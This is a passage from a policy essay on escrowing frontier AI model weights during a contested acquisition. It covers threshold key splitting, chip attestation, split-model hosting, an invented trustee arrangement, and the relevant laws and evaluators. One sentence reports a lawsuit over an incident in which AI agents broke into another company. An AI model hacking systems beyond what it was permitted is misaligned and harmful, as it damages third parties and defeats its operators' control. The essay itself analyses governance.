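If a trustee stores the weights in encrypted form, someone must decide who holds the key. A threshold scheme splits the key among several people so that a set number of them must act together to use it. Adi Shamir published the classic version in 1979. When two people are required, it relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. Arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder, so 13 becomes 2. Each holder gets the height of the line at a different point.

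| Holder | *x* | 7 + 3*x* | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bidder | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Trustee | 3 | 16 | 5 |

The secret is the height at *x* = 0, which nobody receives. Any two holders can work it out:

- **Owner and bidder.** From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7.
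- **Bidder and trustee.** The line goes from 2 to 5, so the slope is again 3. Two steps back from 2 give −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
- **Owner and trustee.** Over two steps the line goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11. Half of 6 is 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The owner knows that the secret plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11, but a secret of 0 fits with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Since the slope was random, each secret is equally likely. The same method works for real keys, which are far too large to guess.

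The trustee can open the vault with either the owner or the bidder, much as TransPerfect's custodian could break a tie between its two owners. The owner and the bidder can also open it without the trustee. That works if they have settled a private dispute, but not if a regulator has forbidden the transfer. If the scheme required all three shares, each holder would have a veto, and losing one share would make the weights permanently unreadable.

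The threshold scheme is vulnerable at two points. Whoever created the key had all of it and may have kept a copy. Later, when two holders combine their shares, the whole key exists again on a computer, and anyone who controls that computer can copy the key or the weights it unlocks. The scheme only controls who can open the weights the first time, so they need other protection after that.

### Decrypting weights inside a chip

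Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a computer is using it. A processor sets aside an area that the rest of the machine can't read, even if an administrator tries. Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell versions of it. Applied to weights in escrow, it would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When the chip loads software, it computes a short number from the code, called a measurement, which changes if anybody alters the code.
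3. The chip signs the measurement with its built-in key and sends it to the holders of the decryption key. This step is called attestation.
4. The holders check that the chip is genuine and that the measurement matches the software they approved. If so, they send the key over an encrypted connection.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model. Only the answers come out.

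Attestation gives an outsider good evidence that a genuine chip is running a particular piece of software. A trustee could therefore let the owner's data centre run the model without giving the owner's staff a readable copy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says developers can already use this method to run private models on hardware they don't own. But attestation proves nothing about other machines, so the owner could pass every check in one building while running an unprotected copy in another. It also doesn't prove that the approved software is safe, so somebody has to read the code.

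The paper, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, describes other limits. Current systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights. They were not designed to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries, such as governments, which may well be parties to a dispute over a frontier model. Chips from different makers also lack a common standard for attestation, and the manufacturer usually manages the keys, so everyone has to trust it as well. Work so far has dealt mostly with running finished models and much less with training them.

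Gekker and colleagues would like to see a "secure weight module", a sealed device that can only store a model's weights and run the model. It would have no operating system for an attacker to exploit and would resist physical tampering. They think it is probably several years from production. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security and would benefit from more funding for the field, but their estimate does little to promote the device.

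Even a perfect device would leak some information about the model, because it has to output the model's answers. A rival can ask a model many questions and train its own on the replies, a technique called distillation. Musk has acknowledged in court that xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data. The owner of a model in escrow could do the same while it was still a customer, so a trustee would have to monitor queries to the model as well as who has its files.

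### A model nobody has in full

Several parties could also run a model jointly, with each holding only part of it. A model processes text in successive stages, so one company can run the first stage and pass the result to the company running the next. However, a participant might collect the missing stages over time. To prevent this, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the stages continually so that old and new versions don't work together.

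Suppose the first stage multiplies a number by 6 and the second by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. The operators then double the first stage to 12 and halve the second to 2.5, which keeps the product at 30. Someone who saved the old first stage and later obtained the new second stage would get 6 × 2.5, or 15. The real method does this with large random matrices and discards them after each change.

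The researchers tested it on two small language models with roughly half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models performed almost exactly as before. A change every 30 seconds slowed them by about 3 per cent. An attacker who combined mismatched parts and tried to repair the model by training would have needed at least 60 per cent of the text required to train it from scratch. It is unknown whether frontier models, which are far larger, would perform as well.

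The method was designed for a crowd of participants, each with a tiny share of the computers. In an invented network with ten stages and ten copies of each, an attacker might run one machine in a thousand. By the paper's approximations, that attacker would probably collect every stage of an ordinary model within about 100 steps, but with the changing stages the chance would still be below one in a billion after a million steps. A contested transfer might have three participants, each with a third of the machines, and the protection doesn't extend to that case. Participants who together hold every stage at the same moment can also assemble the model.

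Joint hosting also makes the service fragile, because if each stage runs in only one place, any participant can stop the model by switching off its own machines. Spare copies of each stage prevent that, but they give the participants more chances to collect the whole model.

### Freezing a system or keeping it running

What an escrow would have to hold depends on its purpose. It could freeze an AI system, so that nobody runs, changes or moves it until the dispute is over, or it could keep the system in service for its customers while a neutral party prevents either side from taking it.

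| Part | To freeze the system | To keep it in service |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and board seats | Enough authority to stop managers from moving or deleting anything | Authority to appoint managers and approve spending |
| Model weights | One tested copy in storage, with all others locked or erased | Working copies on many machines |
| Computing capacity | Storage, and occasional machines for testing | Enough for every customer, with the bills paid |
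| Keys and administrator access | New keys, split among several holders | New keys that operators can use every day |
| Training code and data | A stored copy | A stored copy, unless the model needs further training |
| Key staff | A few people to make and check the deposit | Engineers, security staff and customer support |
| Contracts | Storage, and terms that let the company suspend its service | Suppliers and customers who stay |

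A freeze costs less and is easier to check. Few people need access, the escrow agent has little to do, and a threshold scheme works well because the holders may have to meet only once. But the customers lose the product and the company loses its income. Many customers may never return, as happened to European businesses whose customers left around the time of a sale. A frozen model also falls behind its competitors, and a dispute as long as the Southern Pacific's five years in trust could leave the winner with little of value.

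A running service can't be left alone in the same way. Software needs security repairs, and each repair changes the measurement the chip reports, so somebody has to approve the new version before the key holders release the key to it. If an attacker gets in, the operators may have to cut off users or return to an earlier version of the model within minutes. Gekker and colleagues stress that authority for such decisions must be clear in advance. Two of three key holders are unlikely to agree that fast if they are on different sides of a lawsuit, so an operator whom both sides accept would have to handle routine repairs and emergencies.

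The two can be combined. A trustee could keep the current model in service while forbidding new copies of the weights, further training and the release of any successor, much as a status quo order lets managers pay the staff but not issue shares. This would require everything in the right-hand column of the table, plus a check on how the engineers use their access. OpenAI offered Cursor something similar between August and November, when it kept supplying its existing models but withheld the next ones. Cursor could accept that for eleven weeks because it had other suppliers, but a frontier developer that stopped improving its own model would have nothing else to sell.

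## Could escrow of an AI system work during a contested transfer?

An escrow could probably keep a frontier developer running under neutral control for several months if its staff and suppliers cooperated, but it could not guarantee that neither side had kept a copy of the model.

### Proposals made for other purposes

The nearest published proposals deal with treaties and safety tests rather than takeovers. One is model locking, in which an outside body keeps the key to a trained model. The key controls only finished models, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would combine locking with limits on training. The paper suggests overseers could catch evasion by watching what known developers release. That would miss a copy used only inside the bidder's company, as fingerprints would.

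*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make its promises about AI development believable. The country could place money or computing capacity with a third party, which would return the assets only if the country kept its promises. The paper identifies three difficulties. It is unclear when the assets should be returned, the sums that politicians would accept may be small compared with the value of powerful AI, and a country with powerful AI might simply steal the assets. The third party could respond to a theft by destroying the assets. That threat works for computers, but destroying the escrowed copy of a model would not hurt a thief who already had another copy.

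One trial has put a model under joint control, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). Anthropic supplied the model, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a private set of biology questions. The nonprofit OpenMined put both inside a protected area of a computer, where either party could refuse any computation. The test took less than two hours. The trial is limited evidence about contested transfers, though, because both parties wanted it to succeed and neither had to train the model or serve customers with it.

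An escrow for a takeover therefore has to be invented. Most of its terms can come from railroad trusts, court orders and defence agreements.

### An invented bid

Suppose an American developer has a billion ordinary shares, which trade at $200 each. Unlike Anthropic, it has no class of shares with special voting rights, so whoever buys a majority can choose the board. A cloud company with its own frontier model offers $260 a share. A foreign state's investment fund will supply a third of the money in return for a seat on the bidder's board. The developer's directors object, but the holders of 600 million shares accept, and the bidder pays them $156 billion.

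A merger authority is reviewing the purchase because the two companies compete, and a security agency is reviewing it because of the foreign fund. Suppose also that the bidder may pay before either decides, as railroads could.

The developer signed a standing escrow agreement before anyone bid, much as Dutch companies set up their foundations in advance. The agreement has two triggers because both sides have the most reason to copy or move files between the announcement and the payment. When someone announces an offer for a majority of the votes, the managers must list every copy of the weights and stop making new copies outside approved machines. When the bidder pays two months later, its shares go directly to the trustee.

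A court appoints the trustee from a list of people who have had no dealings with either company, and each side may strike one name. The trustee hires a technical examiner, who reports to the trustee and to both authorities at the same time. The bidder deposits two years of costs at the start so it cannot threaten to stop paying. Neither the trustee nor the examiner may work for either company for three years afterwards.

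The agreement ranks the trustee's duties. The trustee must first keep the weights from leaving the company, then keep both approval and refusal possible, and only then protect the company's value.

### What the trustee holds

The trustee holds 60 per cent of the votes and a tested copy of the weights in storage. A threshold scheme prevents anyone from opening that copy without the trustee, and new machines need the trustee's permission to load the weights.

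For each working copy, the trustee keeps a hash, a short number that changes if the file does. The managers can later prove they still hold the same file without sending it anywhere, which avoids creating more copies for someone to steal. A hash can't show that the file is the real model, so the examiner has to run the file and check.

Cloud providers and other essential suppliers have agreed in advance that moving the shares to the trustee does not count as a change of control. Otherwise, the trustee might hold a majority of the votes but lose access to the computers needed to run the AI system.

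| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, security repairs, ordinary hiring | The managers alone |
| Training runs in a plan filed before the bid | The managers alone, after the examiner checks that the run matches the plan |
| A larger or different training run | The trustee, within ten days |
| Relaxing a safety rule | The trustee, after a report from the examiner |
| Any sale above $1 billion, or any contract with the bidder | The trustee |
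| Copying weights to a new site | The trustee and the security agency |
| Publishing weights | The trustee and both authorities |

The managers can tighten a safety rule without anyone else's approval. Publishing the weights needs the most signatures because nobody can undo it. Gekker and colleagues point out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so an adversary who gets the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

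In an emergency, the trustee, the examiner and the developer's head of security can each stop a model or block an account for 72 hours. After that, the trustee must lift the pause or explain in writing to both authorities why it should continue. The power is limited to stopping models and blocking accounts, so nobody can use an emergency to start a training run or move the weights.

If both authorities approve the purchase, the bidder gets the votes and the keys. If either refuses, the bidder must give up the shares. The trust expires nine months after the payment, and the court can extend it once by three months if the authorities caused the delay. If the trust expires without a decision, that counts as a refusal, because otherwise the bidder would gain control when a regulator was slow.

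After a refusal, the trustee has 90 days to find a buyer both authorities accept. If it can't find one, it distributes the shares to the bidder's shareholders, as Illumina did with most of Grail.

### Eleven months from bid to breakup

In the third month after the announcement, the managers ask to train a successor model using three times as much computing power as any run in their plan. A rival has just released a better model, and the managers expect to lose customers. The examiner reports that the developer has never tested its monitoring at this scale. The trustee allows the run but requires the tests first, which delays it by five weeks.

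In the fourth month, the examiner notices a customer sending millions of similar questions. The customer belongs to the bidder, which is using the answers to train its own model. The trustee closes the account but can't recover the answers.

In the fifth month, the head of security finds that someone has stolen an administrator's password and shuts the model down for nine hours. A shutdown doesn't require a second key holder, so the head of security doesn't have to wait to find one.

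In the eighth month, the merger authority says it would approve the purchase if the bidder sold its own competing model. The security agency refuses approval because it will not accept the foreign fund and the bidder cannot replace the fund's money. Most companies that could afford 600 million shares compete with the developer. The 90 days pass without a buyer, and the trustee distributes the shares, except for the fund's portion, which it sells on the market.

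The shares then trade at $170. The stock the bidder bought for $156 billion is worth $102 billion, so the bidder's investors have lost $54 billion, about a third. Shareholders who accepted the offer keep their $260 per share, while those who refused own shares worth $30 less each than before the bid, in a developer that is still independent.

### Where the terms fail

Ranking this trustee's duties removes most of the contradiction that Quello saw in the Multimedia trustee's orders. This trustee can also replace the directors. But the ranking did not settle the dispute over the training run, because the weights would have stayed inside the company whether the run started at once or five weeks later. The trustee had to use its own judgment to weigh lost customers against a safety risk, because no clause could have settled the question.

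The agreement prevents some of the kinds of influence that reached the Southern Pacific. The developer's managers may not accept the bidder's stock or job offers, and any contract with the bidder needs consent. But no clause can keep the managers from knowing that the bidder may soon be their boss. The bidder can also gain something through the product, as it did by collecting answers, which the examiner caught only after it had begun.

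During escrow, the training plan continues and the bidder's deposit pays bonuses to staff who stay, to slow the decline that European officials found in businesses awaiting sale. These terms would help with ordinary uncertainty, but they would not have kept OpenAI's employees in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the staff reject the trustee's board, the trustee has little to offer them beyond its neutrality and an end date for the arrangement.

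Distributing the shares addresses the STB's fear that no acceptable buyer would remain. But it harms competition, because the same investors own both companies until enough of them sell. An authority might also hesitate to refuse a purchase if refusal would destroy $54 billion. The trust adds to that pressure by letting the bidder pay before the authority decides.

Escrow is harder to enforce on assets abroad. Nexperia's Chinese plants stopped following headquarters' instructions after a Dutch court transferred the voting rights, and staff at a foreign data centre could do the same. The trustee could refuse to let the data centre's machines load the weights again, but machines already running the model would still have them in memory. The developer could limit its weights to a few locations from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes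 this for monitoring how countries use AI, but warns that security strong enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to achieve. The escrow agreement therefore protects weights abroad only as long as the local staff and government respect it.

Court appointment and the right to strike a name prevent either company from choosing the trustee, but they don't protect against a government that wants the model. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which is about escrow of people's identity records, observes that if the state appoints everyone who holds part of a key, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". Three key holders chosen by one security agency might act together. The paper advises against any escrow where judges cannot restrain the holder, and that advice seems equally sound for an AI system.

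No clause covers a copy that someone made and hid before the bid. The managers' inventory depends on their honesty and records. Protected hardware could guard weights that have never left it, but Gekker and colleagues say this is not a complete solution on its own.

### Seven weeks at the top

The strongest practical objection to escrow is that AI systems become outdated faster than regulators decide. The U.S. Code's time limits for reviewing a merger of two large railroads add up to about 455 days after the published notice. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of model capability. It found that the 17 models that led the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change nine times during a full railroad review. Even GPT-4's lead, by far the longest at 352 days, would have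 ended before the decision.

Epoch AI counts even tiny improvements as a change of leader, and says some leads would last moderately longer if it ignored differences too small to be reliable. It also found that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. So a leading model frozen at the start of a 455-day review might have free equivalents about a quarter of the way through.

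Freezing training during escrow can destroy the value the freeze is supposed to protect. If training continues, someone has to decide what to train, which tests are sufficient and when to release the result. A trustee making those decisions is doing an AI developer's job, for which knowledge of companies and trusts is of little use.

But a company can lose first place without being ruined. OpenAI had five of the six longest leads in Epoch AI's data, so it repeatedly lost the lead and regained it. During a dispute, a developer needs to be able to train a successor model. That need is a good argument against a freeze of more than a few weeks, but a weaker one against an escrow that keeps the company working.

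The trustee can also leave most of the research to the managers and their plan. But a plan written before a bid may be out of date within months, and the training runs it doesn't cover, which the trustee must decide on, will tend to be the most important ones. The trustee would probably face at least one such decision in nine months. An outsider with a veto would not be entirely new, since OpenAI's charity already has a committee that can halt a release on safety grounds. But that committee belongs to a permanent organisation and can spend years learning the business.

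A shorter review would help more than any clause. The railroad limits are maximums, and the invented agreement allows only nine months. Its expiry rule gives the bidder's opponents a reason to delay, because they win if time runs out. The court's power to extend the trust reduces this advantage, but an extension makes the escrow last longer.

Some delay may even be worthwhile. If the security agency believes the next model could help someone attack a power grid, it may care little about losing five weeks. Shareholders and customers would bear most of the losses from the delay.

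### Who could order it?

The United States, the EU and Britain have no law written for custody of a disputed AI system. Their authorities would have to use merger, foreign-investment or AI laws, each of which covers part of the problem.

| Law | What the authority could do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US merger law | Delay the purchase, then ask a judge to block it or keep the companies apart | Purchases that do not threaten competition |
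| US foreign-investment law | Suspend the purchase or impose conditions; the president can prohibit it | Purely American buyers |
| EU Merger Regulation | Order interim measures and require trustees as part of a remedy | Mergers below its turnover thresholds, and dangers unrelated to competition |
| EU countries' investment laws | Review or block foreign investments, under rules that differ by country | Most buyers from the same country |
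| EU AI Act | Demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market | Who owns the developer and who holds the weights |
| UK Enterprise Act | Make a hold-separate order and appoint someone to supervise it | Most dangers unrelated to competition |
| UK National Security and Investment Act | Make interim orders and appoint someone to supervise or run activities | Purchases without a sufficient link to Britain |

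American merger law would probably prevent the early payment in the hypothetical case. A bidder must wait for clearance before it takes the shares. Shares held by a trustee count as the bidder's if the bidder has the economic benefit. The wait is short at first, but a request for more documents can extend it by months. If officials still have concerns when the waiting period ends, they need a court order to stop the purchase.

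EU rules are more permissive for public bids. A buyer that promptly notifies the European Commission may take the shares as long as it does not vote them. If 600 million votes went unused, the holders of the other 40 per cent would choose the developer's board. The Commission can let a buyer vote to preserve the value of its investment, and it could presumably require an independent trustee to cast those votes.

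Britain's security law comes closest to the invented agreement. It applies to both British and foreign buyers, and AI is one of the fields in which many buyers must get approval first. A minister can act before the review ends. But a British order could not by itself change the keys on a computer in Texas, so its force would depend on how much the companies had to lose in Britain.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) explains that this problem is general because control of frontier AI is spread across models, computing power and applications in several countries, and no organisation holds all of it. The paper favours several partly independent authorities that watch one another. The invented agreement follows this approach by requiring two approvals, but any disagreement between the authorities then counts against the bidder.

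The clearest gap in American oversight is a hostile bid by a domestic investor with no AI business, because it raises no obvious competition question and involves no foreign owner. Under the approach described in *Entity-Based Regulation*, a court or agency would supervise the company rather than the model.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal for a frontier AI law that would apply to large developers as companies. Such a law would be a natural place for a rule, like the one for broadcasters, requiring approval before control changes hands.

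A state could try a public nuisance claim, which is broader because it needs neither a merger nor a foreign buyer. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. Even so, an order to test models more safely would fall far short of one that gave the models' weights to a trustee.

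If no authority could order an escrow, the developer's board could adopt one itself, and Delaware judges might then have to decide whether it was a fair defence. An August 2026 ruling suggests how they might approach the question. A company that mainly held Bitcoin had rejected an activist fund's nine board candidates, suspecting that the fund wanted to sell the Bitcoin. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Board’s Rejection Of Activist’s Director Nomination Notice* (2026), the court found that even if the worry was reasonable, keeping the candidates off the ballot went too far. The board could have made its case to the shareholders instead.

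A developer's board would have a better argument, because leaked weights can harm people who own no shares. But the board would still be withholding votes from someone who had paid for them. An escrow that ended when the authorities made their decision would be easier to defend than one the board could prolong.

### Cheaper arrangements

The simplest alternative is for the bidder to wait. If it buys nothing until the authorities decide, nobody needs to hold its votes, and only the existing managers need watching. A reverse termination fee can compensate the shareholders for some of the risk. Paramount Skydance's hostile $108.4 billion bid for Warner Bros Discovery included a termination fee of $5.8 billion, about 5 per cent of the bid, according to Prudent Press Agency's *Warner Bros Discovery urges shareholders to reject ‘inadequate’ $108bn Paramount bid*. The target's board still told shareholders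 to reject the offer. A fee also does not stop either side from copying a file.

A status quo order could forbid the company from making new copies of the weights, publishing them or making large sales, while leaving the managers in charge. It would be far cheaper than a trustee with its own staff. But a judge can issue one only after someone files a lawsuit, and a regulator's review of a purchase does not create a dispute about who the directors are. The managers would also keep the weights, so someone would have to check that they obeyed the order.

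Outside evaluators could do some of that checking. In September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four may see source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to researchers, as each evaluation requires. An evaluator with that access would already know the business when a bid arrived, unlike many of the trustees in the European study.

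Most of these evaluators would not meet a railroad regulator's standard of independence, because the developers choose them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information and does not seek to approve whole reports.

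The evaluators' finances differ too. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers give it access to their models. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is also its business partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Canadian National's 1998 trust agreement would not have allowed such a business relationship.

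In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told an evaluator about an unlisted copy of the weights during a hostile bid, the managers could make that hard to report by refusing to confirm it. A court or regulator would need to take over the evaluator's contract as soon as a bid began.

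Evaluators also can't order anyone to delete the copy. The advocacy group ARI argues that the government must approve private assurers and keep the authority to act when they fail. That is right for a takeover, because the company that hired the evaluator is a party to the dispute.

Before a bid closes, waiting is probably better than escrow. The bidder can promise a fee, and an evaluator who reports to the authorities can monitor the model weights. A trustee is worth appointing once the buyer already owns the shares, as Wingtech did at Nexperia and Illumina did at Grail, because someone then has to vote them.
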